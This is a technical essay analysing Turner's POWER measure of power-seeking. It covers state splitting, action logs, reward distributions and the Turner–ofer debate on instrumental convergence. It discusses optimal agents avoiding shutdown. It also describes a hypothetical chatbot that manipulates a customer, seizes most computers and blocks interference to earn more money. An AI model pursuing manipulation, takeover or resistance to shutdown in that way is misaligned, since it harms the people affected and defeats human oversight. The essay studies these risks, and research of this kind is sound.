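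"Alive" ranks higher for every m, but the size of its lead depends on m in a way that differs between distributions:

| Versions of each state, m | Uniform from 0 to 1 | Standard Gaussian | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto-type, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.504 | 1.066 | 4.07 |
| 100 | 0.0066 | 0.370 | 1.095 | 12.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.303 | 1.098 | 41.03 |

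The columns use different units, so values are comparable only within a column. For uniform rewards, the lead is 3m/(3m + 1) − m/(m + 1) = 2m/((3m + 1)(m + 1)), which shrinks roughly like 2/(3m) because both states' values approach the maximum reward of 1. The Gaussian lead also shrinks towards 0, but so slowly that it is still about 0.21 when every state has a million versions.

For exponential rewards, the lead is 1/(m + 1) + 1/(m + 2) + … + 1/(3m), which is the difference of two harmonic sums. It grows with m and tends to ln 3, about 1.099.

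If u is uniform between 0 and 1, then 1/√u − 1 is a Pareto-type reward with index 2. The largest of n rewards comes from the smallest of n uniform numbers, which has density n(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹. Integrating gives an expected maximum of (2/1) × (4/3) × (6/5) × … × (2n/(2n − 1)) − 1, which is close to √(πn) − 1 for large n. The gap between the two values therefore grows without limit, while their ratio approaches √3, or about 1.73.

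So splitting every terminal state into the same number of versions still changes how much better it is to be alive. With the right reward distribution and enough versions, that advantage can vanish or become very large. Choosing the best of m versions is equivalent to drawing a single reward from the distribution of the best of m draws, so splitting every terminal state into m versions to choose from has exactly the same effect on these figures as changing the reward distribution. When transitions are random, either change can reverse rankings.

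In the earlier example, the agent chooses among three terminal states from state A, while from state B a fair coin sends it either to one fixed terminal state or to a choice among twenty. With all-or-nothing rewards and p = 0.01, B ranks higher, with a value of 0.096 against 0.030 for A. Suppose every terminal state is now split into 100 versions that the agent can choose among. The chance that at least one version of a given state has reward 1 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.634. State A offers 300 versions, so its value is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.951. The value of state B is the average of 0.634 and very nearly 1, which is 0.817. A now ranks higher, as it does with any number of versions per state from 35 up.

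Chance splits can reverse the order in the opposite direction, and two versions per state are enough. Under uniform rewards, A leads B by 0.750 to 0.726. If every terminal state is split into two versions and a fair coin picks one, each state's effective reward is the average of two uniform draws, which makes values near 1 rarer. The average gap between two such effective rewards is 7/30. By the rule for symmetric distributions, the best of three exceeds the mean by 3/4 of that gap, or 0.175, so A is worth 0.5 + 0.175 = 0.675. The best of twenty exceeds the mean by about 0.362, so B is worth 0.5 + 0.362/2 = 0.681. B now ranks higher, although the split treats every terminal state alike and leaves the agent's options unchanged.

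### What the agent's encodings fix

In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner replies that states can't be split at will. He traces the MDP back to how engineers train an agent. They train a policy function, which takes an observation and outputs an action or a probability for each action. To build it, they have to decide how to encode observations and actions. An observation might be a set of camera images or a Pac-Man game screen, and an action might be a number from 1 to 10 that is sent to a motor or to the computer running the game. These two encodings form an interface between the agent and its environment.

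Now suppose that what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and on its latest action, whatever happened earlier. The observations can then serve as the states of an MDP. The encodings supply its states and actions, and the environment supplies the transition probabilities, so no further modelling decision remains. (Turner sets aside hardware failures and stray gamma rays, which he does not think worth modelling here. He also thinks, without arguing for it, that the point carries over to agents that observe only part of the state.)

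On this view, "the red ghost is really 5 googolplex states" is a factual claim about the agent's encoding. It implies that one could, at least in theory, write reward functions that distinguish 5 googolplex variants of the same game over. Turner accepts that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because they would have so many choices. But anyone can test the claim by examining the encoding, and it is false. He adds that we may be unsure how an agent encodes its observations, but this does not justify assuming whatever encoding we like.

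No game screen could show 5 googolplex variants. Giving each one a distinct label would require labels about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits long, while the observable universe is usually estimated to contain around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The objection doesn't require a googolplex of game-over states. In the small model, where survival leads to three outcomes, four versions of the game-over state are enough to reverse the ranking. A game-over screen that showed which of four directions Pac-Man was facing would provide them, if the player could choose the direction just before dying. Survival in the full game leads to far more outcomes, so reversing the ranking would take many more versions. Whether a particular encoding has that many is still a factual question, as Turner maintains, but answering it requires examining the encoding and the controls, not just pointing out that a googolplex is absurd.

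### Who chooses the interface

A commenter on the essay, Adam, agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with his reasons. He wrote that once someone has chosen an interface, the world more or less fixes the MDP, but that this only moves the subjective decision to the choice of interface. His example was a version of Pac-Man with just three states: the starting state, the red ghost, and "live-happily-ever-after". In that version, staying alive is no longer a way of gaining power, because each action leads to one terminal state and both terminal states have a POWER of 1/2. Adam's example merges states where the critic's splits them, but either change can remove the advantage of survival.

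Adam suggested that modellers face a trade-off. Fewer states make a model simpler and easier to use, while more states let it capture subtle cases and perform better. On this view, modellers would reject his three-state Pac-Man because it performs poorly, and needlessly detailed models because they are too complex. He doubted that there is one true encoding, but expected that the reasonable ones are mostly similar and probably agree about which actions gain power. The even splits above give some reason for caution about that agreement. Doubling the number of versions of every state is a modest refinement, yet it reversed the order of A and B when chance chose between the versions.

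Turner replied that the interface depends on the agent's architecture, which is an empirical matter. Adam thought the subjective decision lay in the choice of architecture. He also worried that, in practice, if one had to run optimal agents and watch them to learn the structure of the MDP, the theory could not help anyone avoid building agents that seek power. Turner answered that nobody has to run anything, because the encodings and the dynamics determine the model, and the theorems then give predictions.

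After the two had continued their discussion in private, Turner publicly described a procedure for making predictions. It starts with the underlying environment and the different encodings that engineers might give an agent. For each encoding, one chooses a distribution over the goals the agent is likely to receive, then works out what the theory predicts. Turner claimed that once we have stated our beliefs about architectures, and about rewards given each architecture, the prediction involves no further subjective choices. He did not claim that there is "One Architecture To Rule Them All". He found it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but said he was not yet claiming this.

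In the small model, we might give a 90 per cent chance to an encoding with one game-over state and a 10 per cent chance to one with so many versions of that state to choose from that dying is almost always optimal. If the discount rate is close to 1 and rewards are i.i.d. and continuous, the probability that dying is optimal is about 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.325, so staying alive is still the better guess. To overturn this conclusion, a critic would have to argue that the finely divided encoding is likely, not just conceivable.

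For predictions about a given agent, whose encodings are known or can be found out, Turner's reply seems right about which states to list, but it does not determine the reward distribution. If an encoding shows which way Pac-Man was facing, we can reward dying while facing north, but that does not make anyone likely to want to. Turner says that the encodings determine which reward functions we can express, and that a theory should reflect this. Drawing an independent reward for every state that the encoding can express is a further assumption, and the k/(k + 1) result for the chosen split depends on it. His procedure allows for a better assumption, because it requires us to specify the goals we actually expect to give the agent.

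Comparisons between agents are harder to justify. Suppose two programs play the same game with the same controls, but one is shown a blank game-over screen and the other is shown which of four directions Pac-Man was facing. In the small model, "caught" has a POWER of 1/2 for the first program and, if the player can choose the direction, 4/5 for the second. Yet both programs can cause exactly the same events. The difference of 0.3 comes from the goals each calculation averages over, so it does not measure a difference in ability. The same problem arises when two people describe one agent in different ways, or when the agent is a person or a company, for which no engineer has specified an encoding.

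Turner has granted in another discussion that some predictions depend on how finely a model divides its outcomes. The example was a robot that can either break a vase as it moves forward or leave it intact. A critic observed that every reward function favouring an intact vase has a mirror image favouring a broken one, obtained by swapping the rewards of states that differ only in the vase. Turner explained that he had meant only that most optimal agents will not break the vase straight away if the two actions lead to similar futures. They might still tend to break it eventually, he wrote, "depending on the granularity and balance of final states". For example, suppose that rewards are i.i.d. and continuous, that the discount rate is close to 1, and that the robot can reach any final state. With one final state for an intact vase and one for a broken vase, an optimal robot ends up breaking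 it under half of all reward functions. If the model instead has nine final states for a broken vase, one for each pattern the shards can form, the share rises to 90 per cent.

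## Recording every action in a blog that no one reads

On 28 April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith published his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which referred readers to Turner's work for a formal definition of power. In the comments over the next four weeks, a reader called ofer argued that POWER doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by "power".

The discussion began with Rohin Shah's example of a student who must choose between going straight to college and taking a gap year. If nineteen of twenty possible careers require college, a student on a gap year can still reach all twenty, but a student who has gone to college can reach only nineteen. With i.i.d. uniform rewards and a discount rate very close to 1, the POWER of the gap year is 20/21, or 0.952, and the POWER of college is 19/20, or 0.950. ofer objected that people don't become less powerful by paying tuition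 or getting a vaccine merely because they can no longer choose whether to do so. He thought POWER might match the ordinary concept of power under some other reward distribution, perhaps a very complicated one.

Turner replied that the comparison depends on patience. A student with a lower discount rate has more POWER at college because college gives quicker access to most careers. He also thought nobody should need to contort the reward distribution to get reasonable results.

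ofer then supposed that the student writes down every action in a blog that no one reads, and that the modeller includes the blog's content in the state. The blog has no effect on the student's life, yet according to ofer it makes the POWER of all states equal. This is the comment that Turner quotes at the start of *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. The blog is an example of an action log, a part of the state that records every action taken so far and affects nothing else.

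### A log with room for two actions

The five-state example is enough to test the claim. Suppose the agent has two buttons. At "start", button 1 switches the agent off and button 2 leads to "fork". At "fork", button 1 leads to "left" and button 2 to "right". In "off", "left" and "right", neither button does anything. Without a log, the POWER of "off" is 1/2 and the POWER of "fork" is 2/3.

We now add a log with room for two actions. If the agent presses button 1 at "start", it is switched off and the log reads "1". The second press has no effect on the world, but it changes the log to "11" or "12". These are two different states, each with its own reward. From "fork", where the log reads "2", the agent can reach "left" with the log "21" or "right" with the log "22". The log is then full, so all four states are terminal.

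A switched-off agent can therefore choose between two terminal states, just like an agent at the fork, and both have a POWER of 2/3. At a discount rate close to 1, the log also raises the probability that switching off is optimal from 1/3 to 1/2, because two of the four terminal states are now versions of "off", instead of one of three.

The calculation assumes that a switched-off agent still has two buttons to press. MDPs are usually defined with the same actions available in every state. This convention is harmless without a log, because a button that does nothing adds no outcomes, but with a log each such button adds one. If a switched-off agent had only one button, the log could continue in only one way, and the POWER of "off" would be 1/2 again. With a thousand buttons that do nothing, its POWER would be 1000/1001.

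### Why equal trees give equal values

With a log, different sequences of actions always lead to different states because their records differ, so the possible futures form a tree. If every state has the same number of actions, b, each state before the last layer branches into b new ones. This is what ofer means by a tree with a constant branching factor.

States at the same depth have equal POWER. The explanation starts with the terminal states in the last layer. Their rewards are i.i.d., so their optimal values are independent and have the same probability distribution.

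One step before the terminal states, a state's optimal value is its own reward plus γ times the largest of b terminal values. These rewards and terminal values have the same distributions for every state at this depth, so the optimal values are identically distributed. They are also independent, because no two of these states share a successor. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, back to the start, so states at the same depth have the same average optimal value. They also have the same POWER, because POWER subtracts the present reward, whose average is the same everywhere, and multiplies by a constant. This holds for any i.i.d. reward distribution with a finite mean, not only the uniform one.

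ofer sometimes writes that POWER is equal in all states, and sometimes that it is equal in all states the agent can reach at a given time step. For a finite tree, the second version is the correct one. In the example with two buttons and room for two actions, POWER in the limit of discount rate 1 is 4/5 at the start, 2/3 after one action and 1/2 after two, because the agent has four, two and then one terminal state left to choose from.

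Turner objected that the argument implies an infinite state space, which his theorems do not cover. The state space would be infinite if the log never filled up, since POWER counts rewards over an endless series of time steps. ofer answered that a finite tree is enough if each state in the last layer has a self-loop, an action that leads back to the same state. These are ordinary terminal states, where rewards continue without any new states. With two buttons and a log that has room for twenty actions, the tree has 2²¹ − 1 (2,097,151) states.

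The log needs enough room. If it can hold only the first action in the five-state example, it is full before the agent reaches its second choice, so the values stay at 1/2 and 2/3.

### From the blog to the positions of atoms

Turner called the claim about trees "superficially correct" and listed several complications, such as agents that see only part of the state. He also complained that one can make POWER give odd results by insisting on "really weird modelling choices" and pretending that the model still describes the original situation well. He accepted that POWER depends to some extent on such choices, but he thought the right response was to check that a conclusion holds under plausible modelling choices.

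ofer replied that the problem doesn't require anything as contrived as a blog. Consider a model in which the state lists the location of every atom. Any two different sequences of actions will probably leave at least a few atoms in different places, so the world itself serves as the log. Here, too, POWER under i.i.d. rewards is equal for all states at the same depth.

Describing the world by listing every atom creates a more serious difficulty than the blog, because such a description, though perhaps impractical, is hardly weird. A prisoner and a rich person can make roughly the same bodily movements, and each sequence of movements leaves its own arrangement of atoms. If both have the same number of possible movements at every step and live equally long, they have the same POWER.

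ofer later stated the condition more precisely. The argument works whenever someone who knows the present state could infer the complete action history from it. He added that this holds in any deterministic, time-reversible environment, except where several actions produce the same transition. In such an environment, the present state determines the previous one, and comparing the two reveals which action the agent took. Repeating this step recovers the whole history.

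For a state to reveal the agent's full history, each state must have only one possible predecessor. Being able to undo each action isn't enough. On a circular track, an agent can undo a clockwise step with an anticlockwise one, but taking the two steps in either order returns it to the same place, so its position doesn't reveal its history. Whether an atom-level model meets the condition depends on how the agent's choices affect the atoms. Different histories may lead to the same state if the agent writes each new message over the last one, but not if it writes each message in blank space.

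ofer's exception also covers the case that matters most in Turner's examples. Once a robot is destroyed, all its actions produce the same transition, because none of them does anything. The atoms may preserve everything that the robot did beforehand, but they record none of its later choices. ofer accepted this consequence in the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. If an agent can lose its ability to influence the environment, he wrote, the state graph is never a tree with constant branching, however complex the environment is, and POWER can generally be expected to go along with keeping that ability. So listing every atom removes the difference between the prisoner and the rich person, but not the difference between being alive and being dead.

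He also conceded that POWER with i.i.d. rewards may match the intuitive concept well in many gridworlds. This is because different paths in a gridworld can lead to the same cell. On an open grid, there are 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences of ten moves in four directions, but they end in only 121 different cells. Walls and dead ends reduce the number of cells within reach, and POWER reflects that. If the state included a log of the moves, walking into a wall would count as a new outcome, and a dead end would have as much POWER as the centre of the maze.

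The concession applies more clearly to the measure than to the theorems about it. In a 2022 comment on Carlsmith's *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, ofer wrote that Turner's theorems may not apply to models with loops other than those at terminal states. Most gridworlds have such loops, since an agent can usually return to a state it has left.

### A chatbot that keeps writing

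ofer's next example was a chatbot that works as a salesperson. The state is all the text that the chatbot and the customer have written so far. If that includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, ofer argued, then POWER under i.i.d. rewards is constant. The unread messages play the same part as the unread blog.

However, POWER is constant only if the customer is equally unpredictable in every conversation. Suppose that at one point in a conversation, the chatbot has two possible closing messages, each with a predictable reply. It can choose between two outcomes, so its POWER is 2/3 under uniform rewards. At the same point in another conversation, it also has two closing messages, but each gets one of two replies with equal probability. Each message is then worth the average of two uniform draws. The average gap between two such averages is 7/30, so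 POWER is 1/2 + 7/60, or about 0.617. The condition holds in a version that ofer described later, where the chatbot's own messages fully determine the state.

Turner agreed that POWER is constant in the chatbot model and saw no problem with that. He thought the model contained no instrumental convergence, which is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival or resources. Nothing the customer does can stop the chatbot from writing, so the chatbot doesn't need to protect its ability to write.

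ofer then made the model much larger. The state now lists every atom in an Earth-like world, and at each time step the chatbot's text simply appears somewhere in it. If the chatbot's reward is the money that the customer pays, its best plan might be to write text that manipulates the customer, takes over most of the world's computers and prevents anyone from interfering. To ofer, this was instrumental convergence in a model where POWER is constant.

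Turner replied that ofer had described an incentive under one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. In what he called "a knock-down argument", he said that if every sequence of messages leads to its own state, the model has the same structure as one in which the agent writes a string into a numbered slot at each time step. What optimal agents tend to do can't depend on whether we call the states "slots" or "Earth". There is plainly no tendency to take over the world in the slot model, so there can't be one in the Earth model either.

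With i.i.d. rewards, each state gets an independent draw regardless of what it represents, so only the shape of the graph can matter, and the two graphs have the same shape. This makes i.i.d. rewards strange when the states are very detailed, because rewards are assigned the same way to a world full of people and computers as to a row of empty slots. ofer had said that he wasn't making a claim about most reward functions, because a goal drawn uniformly from all possible ones didn't seem relevant to the systems we are likely to meet.

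### The security camera and the sealed box

To generalise the point, ofer proposed adding an action log to any environment. The log affects nothing else, yet it makes POWER under i.i.d. rewards equal. If Turner were right that every such tree lacks instrumental convergence, adding the log would eliminate instrumental convergence, which made no sense to ofer. He also saw nothing special about the log. If a robot works in a room with a security camera and the state includes the recorded video, the video has the same effect.

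Turner pointed out that a camera can't record the choices of a robot that has been blown up, whereas the log "supernaturally" keeps recording them.

The five-state example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the agent is still switched on in "left" and "right", so that a camera can keep recording its actions there. For a log or video with room for n actions, an agent at the fork has n − 1 recorded actions left and can choose among 2ⁿ⁻¹ terminal states. A switched-off agent has the same number if recording continues after shutdown, but only one if it stops. With uniform rewards, POWER in the limit of discount rate 1 is as follows:

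| Room for | POWER of "fork" | POWER of "off", recording continues | POWER of "off", recording stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No actions | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 actions | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 3 actions | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 5 actions | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.500 |
| 10 actions | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.500 |

A camera that stops recording at shutdown increases the lead of "fork" from 0.167 to almost 0.5 instead of making the values equal, because only an agent that is still running can choose what the video shows. Turner is therefore right that the camera and the log have different effects, at least when the agent loses all influence.

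ofer's answer was to replace death with confinement. Suppose the robot is sealed in a box and can't influence anything outside it. If the box is a small enough fraction of the environment, he argued, this is functionally equivalent to being dead. But the robot can still move its arms, and each sequence of movements leaves the atoms in the box in a different arrangement. If it has as many distinguishable movements as a free robot, its POWER is the same, as in the column where recording continues.

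I.i.d. POWER over detailed states thus sharply distinguishes no influence from a little, but not a little from a great deal. Turner's point about the camera doesn't help here, because the box needs no supernatural recording.

### Goals that depend on the log

Turner defended the equal values mainly by appealing to the goals that a log makes possible. He quoted Shah's argument that any behaviour, even a robot's constant twitching, maximises some utility function over histories. One such function assigns 1 to each action the robot would take after a given history and 0 to every other action.

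A log lets a reward function over states favour any particular sequence of actions. In the five-state example, assigning a reward of 1 to the state with the log "12" and 0 to all others makes the agent switch itself off and then press button 2. Without the log, no reward function can favour pressing button 2 over button 1 after shutdown, because both presses leave the agent in the same state. With the log, each of the four action sequences is optimal for a quarter of all reward functions as the discount rate approaches 1. No single sequence is optimal for most goals in this model, so Turner considers equal POWER the correct result.

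He accepted that rewards based on ordinary states don't always favour survival, but said the exceptions seem harder to write down. As a challenge, he asked ofer for a reward function on Pac-Man's ordinary states that, with a discount rate close to 1, would make an optimal player begin by circling the level anticlockwise. Such functions provably exist, he said. The task is easier with an action log, because one can simply reward every state whose log starts with the required moves.

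ofer agreed that a log makes it easier to reward a given sequence of actions, but he didn't see why this should make instrumental convergence disappear. It is also trivial to write a reward function without instrumental convergence when there is no log, since a constant one will do. The log was only a tiny part of the environment, he argued, so its presence shouldn't affect what is true of most objectives.

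Turner answered that the log is special because of its structure, not its size, since the state separates neatly into an action history and everything else. ofer replied that his argument requires only that the history can be inferred from the state.

ofer is right that, when calculating POWER, it doesn't matter whether the log is separate from the rest of the state. An i.i.d. draw treats a state the same way whether its description contains a legible log or a scattered pattern of atoms from which the same history could be reconstructed. But Turner is right that even a small log can matter. A log of ten button presses takes up only ten bits, yet it can turn one state into 1,024, and i.i.d. rewards give each of them a separate draw. Almost all the variation in reward between those states then comes from the log. ofer's intuition that a tiny log shouldn't matter is reasonable for goals that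 are mostly about other things, but it doesn't hold for i.i.d. goals.

### What each expects of the measure

The two agreed on most of the mathematics. Turner accepted that one can add a log to any environment and that doing so makes POWER equal under i.i.d. rewards. ofer accepted that the argument fails where an agent can lose all influence. They disagreed about whether the equal values count against the measure.

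ofer was judging POWER as a measure of influence. By that standard, an unread blog shouldn't change the result, and a robot in a sealed box should score lower than a free one. His examples show that POWER with i.i.d. rewards fails both tests once the states are detailed enough. They don't show that it fails in simpler models, or that it can't tell a living agent from a dead one.

Turner used POWER to study what optimal agents tend to do in a given model with a given distribution of goals. If the model lets goals depend on the log, the result should reflect that, and his defence shows that it does so consistently. The log makes the two first moves in the five-state example equally valuable and equally likely to be optimal. But his defence doesn't include a reason to expect goals of this kind. A designer who drew a separate reward for every possible blog would get an agent that cared mainly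 about what the blog said.

Turner didn't expect anyone to do that. He wrote that the goals we might want to give an agent are very structured, so he still expected to see instrumental convergence in practice. ofer had introduced the blog to argue that POWER needs a well-chosen reward distribution. If the rewards in the five-state example ignore the log, all versions of "off" have the same reward, and the POWER of "off" is 1/2 again.

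## Giving similar states similar rewards

An unread blog stops affecting POWER once the rewards ignore it. A modeller can handle many other splits the same way, by drawing one reward for each original state and giving that reward to every version of the state. The number of versions she lists then doesn't affect POWER.

### Why copied rewards preserve every value

Suppose that a finer model splits some states of a coarser one, and that both models have the same actions. For each state x of the finer model, let m(x) be the coarser state that x is a version of. A state that was not split is its own only version. Let T(t | s, a) be the coarser model's probability that action a leads from s to t. The finer model's dynamics reduce to the coarser model's if, for every finer state x, action a and coarser state t, the probabilities that a leads from x to the versions of t add up to T(t | m(x), a).

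Under that condition, and with carried-over rewards, the optimal value of x in the finer model equals that of m(x) in the coarser one for each individual reward function.

To prove it, let Vₙ(s) be the most that an agent can expect to collect from s in n time steps of the coarser model, with V₀(s) = 0. An agent with n + 1 steps left collects the present reward and then has n steps left, so

Vₙ₊₁(s) = R(s) + γ × max over a of Σ T(t | s, a) Vₙ(t), where the sum runs over all states t.

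Let Wₙ(x) be the same quantity in the finer model, and suppose that Wₙ(y) = Vₙ(m(y)) for every state y. Then all versions of t have the same n-step value, Vₙ(t). An agent that takes action a in x reaches some version of t with total probability T(t | m(x), a), so its expected n-step value after the move is the same sum as in the coarser model. The present reward is also the same, because x has the reward of m(x). Hence Wₙ₊₁(x) = Vₙ₊₁(m(x)). Since W₀ and V₀ are both 0, the two quantities agree for every n by induction. The rewards after the first n steps have a total weight of γⁿ/(1 − γ), which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the full optimal values also agree.

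Because the values agree for each reward function, their averages and POWER also agree under any reward distribution. The same actions also remain optimal. In the robot and vase example, the nine patterns of shards now have the same reward, and the proportion of goals under which the robot breaks the vase falls from 90 per cent back to half.

The result holds for both chosen and chance splits. In the Pac-Man model, the best of k identical rewards and their average both equal that same reward, so "caught" keeps a POWER of 1/2 and the option of dying keeps its value. For a chosen split, if k actions lead to k versions of "game over", the coarser model must also have k actions at that point, all leading to the single original state. Adding these duplicate actions can't raise the maximum.

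The condition on the dynamics excludes splits that reveal a real difference in what the agent can do. Suppose a modeller divides "fork" into a version where both exits are open and a version where the right exit is locked. Even with carried-over rewards, the open version has a POWER of 2/3 and the locked one has 1/2, and a remedy should not hide this difference.

### Freshly drawn rewards

Drawing new i.i.d. rewards for the finer model breaks the result, because the proof needs all versions of t to have the same value. Rewards that are i.i.d. over the original states are never i.i.d. over the versions when carried over, because two versions of a state always get the same reward, while two independent draws from a non-degenerate distribution sometimes differ.

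Turner made this point about the action log in his exchange with ofer. He started from i.i.d. uniform rewards in a model without a log and supposed that most of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. He observed that when this distribution is translated to the logged model, it no longer spreads reward uniformly over the states, and every reward function it can produce has the "rather unusual property" of ignoring the log. The translated goals make each action optimal as often as before, so they still favour avoiding shutdown, unlike new uniform rewards drawn over the logged states.

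Turner described the translated distribution as imposing heavy structural assumptions. It does look contrived if we start from the logged model, but it is the simplest distribution available for the original model. From there, the fresh draw is the odd one, because it allows goals that depend on a blog nobody reads. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either list of states, so treating one as the natural place to draw rewards needs some other justification.

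### When the versions are only partly alike

Copying assumes that no goal distinguishes between versions at all, which is often too strong. Someone might care a little which way Pac-Man was facing when he died.

To model partial similarity, let the i-th of a state's k versions have reward √r × Z + √(1 − r) × Yᵢ, where Z is a standard Gaussian draw shared by all k versions and each Yᵢ is an independent standard Gaussian draw. Every reward then has variance r + (1 − r) = 1, and the rewards of any two versions have correlation r. The rewards range from independent at r = 0 to identical at r = 1.

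The agent gets the shared part of the reward whichever version it chooses, and that part averages 0. The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − r) times its value for k independent draws, which is 2.508 × √(1 − r) for 100 versions of "game over". The best of three independent survival outcomes has an expected reward of 0.846, so staying alive ranks higher only if √(1 − r) is below 0.846/2.508, or 0.337. This requires a correlation above about 0.886.

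For any fixed correlation below 1, enough versions still overtake survival, since the expected maximum of independent Gaussian draws grows without limit. The number required rises steeply:

| Correlation between versions | Versions needed for "caught" to overtake "alive" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 22 |
| 0.9 | about 160 |
| 0.95 | about 7,600 |
| 0.99 | about 4 × 10¹⁶ |

Even a correlation of 0.99 does not solve the problem, because including an action log in the state can quickly create 4 × 10¹⁶ ways of dying without anyone listing them by hand. With two buttons, the number of possible logs doubles with each press and exceeds that figure at the 56th.

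Chance splits also reduce average achievable value less when the versions have similar rewards. The average of k rewards has variance r + (1 − r)/k, which approaches r instead of 0 as k grows. Suppose the agent can accept either that average or an independent standard Gaussian alternative. By the earlier formula for two Gaussian options, the better one has an expected reward of √(1 + variance)/√(2π). This is 0.564 without a split. With very many versions, it falls to 0.399 if their rewards are independent, but only to 0.550 if their correlation is 0.9.

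Giving similar states similar rewards also preserves the lead of "alive" when every terminal state is split into m versions. With independent Gaussian rewards, this lead shrinks towards 0 as m grows, because the best of very many draws barely varies from one group to the next. With correlated rewards, the versions in a group share a component that does vary between groups. In the limit, the three survival groups differ only in this component, so the lead tends to √r × 0.846, which is 0.803 for r = 0.9.

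### Ever finer states

A modeller can divide a continuous quantity in a state, such as a position or an angle, as finely as they like. For example, a robot might turn to face some direction and then stay that way permanently. A free robot can face any direction, while a restricted one can only face directions within a given quarter of the compass. The free robot always has four times as many directions to choose from, but with i.i.d. rewards, the difference between the two robots' average achievable value disappears in the limit as the compass is divided more finely.

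Suppose instead that nearby directions get nearly equal rewards. For example, let direction θ have reward A cos θ + B sin θ, where A and B are independent standard Gaussian draws. Each direction's reward is standard Gaussian, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and the rewards of two directions an angle d apart have correlation cos d. This reward function is a smooth Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly Gaussian and change gradually from point to point.

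A and B are the coordinates of an arrow with random length and direction. The reward for facing a given direction is the arrow's length times the cosine of the angle between that direction and the arrow. The free robot faces along the arrow, so its reward is the arrow's full length, which averages √(π/2), or about 1.253.

Now let the robot be confined to an arc of L radians. If the arrow points into the arc, the robot again gets the full length. If not, it faces the nearer end of the arc, at an angle from the arrow of anything between 0 and π − L/2. Averaging over all arrow directions gives the fraction

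(L + 2 ∫ cos x dx)/2π, with x running from 0 to π − L/2,

which equals (L + 2 sin(L/2))/2π. For a quarter of the compass, L is π/2 and the fraction is 0.475, so the restricted robot gets 0.475 × 1.253, or 0.595.

The table gives the expected reward of the best direction for each robot, with the listed directions evenly spaced:

| Directions on the compass | I.i.d. uniform, free | I.i.d. uniform, restricted | I.i.d. Gaussian, free | I.i.d. Gaussian, restricted | Smooth, free | Smooth, restricted |
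|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 1.029 | 0 | 1.128 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.976 | 0.909 | 2.161 | 1.539 | 1.252 | 0.541 |
| 400 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 2.968 | 2.508 | 1.253 | 0.590 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | none | none | 1.253 | 0.595 |

With i.i.d. uniform rewards, the average achievable value approaches the same maximum for both robots, and with i.i.d. Gaussian rewards it grows without bound for both. Only the smooth rewards give finite limits that reflect how far each robot can turn.

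Dudley's entropy bound, a general result named after the mathematician Richard Dudley, explains the difference. It limits the expected maximum of a Gaussian process with mean 0. The distance between two states is the square root of the average squared difference between their rewards. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of states such that every state in the region lies within distance ε of one of them. The expected maximum is at most a fixed constant times the integral of √(ln N(ε)) from ε = 0 to the largest distance between two states in the region.

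For n independent standard Gaussian rewards, any two states are √2 apart. No state is within a smaller distance ε of another, so N(ε) = n and the bound grows like √(ln n). For the smooth rewards, two directions an angle d apart are at distance √(2 − 2 cos d), which is at most d. On an arc of length L, at most L/ε + 1 directions are therefore needed to put every direction within ε of one of them, however many directions the model includes. The integral of √(ln(L/ε + 1)) is finite and grows with L.

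Smoothness has to hold at the right scale. Suppose that goals depend only on the robot's angle θ to a square grid of streets, so that the reward is A cos 4θ + B sin 4θ. This is also a smooth Gaussian process, but it repeats every quarter turn, so the restricted robot can satisfy any of these goals as well as the free one can. Both robots have an average achievable value of 1.253.

The bound also depends on what kind of detail a refinement adds. Dividing an angle more finely leaves the bound finite, but recording further independent quantities, such as the positions of more atoms, multiplies the number of stand-ins needed. If each new quantity matters as much as the others, the bound grows like the square root of the number of quantities.

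### Rewards built from features

Turner suggested one possible source of the similarities in his first discussion with ofer. He wrote that a more complete analysis of real situations would account for how the agent probably represents its environment. A planning agent's world model may describe things by learned concepts instead of listing atoms. If rewards depend on those concepts, he expected the intuitive interpretation of POWER to return. He gave no calculation then, and later said he had been thinking about how such representations interact with his theorems but had not covered this in his essay on Pac-Man.

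For example, suppose ten features describe each state, such as the number of dots eaten and the direction faced. Each possible value of each feature gets its own Gaussian draw with variance 1/10, and a state's reward is the sum of the ten draws for its features. If two states agree on nine features, their rewards have a correlation of 0.9. If the game-over screen has four versions that differ only in the direction Pac-Man was facing, being able to choose among them is worth √0.1 × 1.029, or 0.325. This is well below the 0.846 for three independent survival outcomes, so four versions of "game over" no longer reverse the ranking.

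The same construction can limit how much an action log adds to a state's value if later entries matter less and less. Suppose each entry adds to the reward a standard Gaussian draw for the button pressed, multiplied by a weight that starts at 0.1 and halves with each further entry. With two buttons, choosing the better draw at each entry adds 0.564 times the weight on average. The weights sum to less than 0.2, so a log of any length adds at most 0.113 to a state's value. With equal weights, every further entry would add the same amount and the total would have no limit.

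For the robot in the sealed box, learned concepts would presumably group most arrangements of its atoms as the same situation. Its many arm movements would then add little or nothing to its score, which would be lower than a free robot's, as ofer thought it should be. This depends entirely on which concepts the agent has learned, and an agent trained to catalogue arm positions would have different ones.

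### A preference for short descriptions

ofer proposed weighting reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them. He thought this should involve a simplicity prior, which is a probability distribution that gives more weight to reward functions with shorter descriptions. A goal that mentions the amount of money paid takes few words to state. A table with an independent random number for every arrangement of atoms has no short description, so the prior gives it almost no weight.

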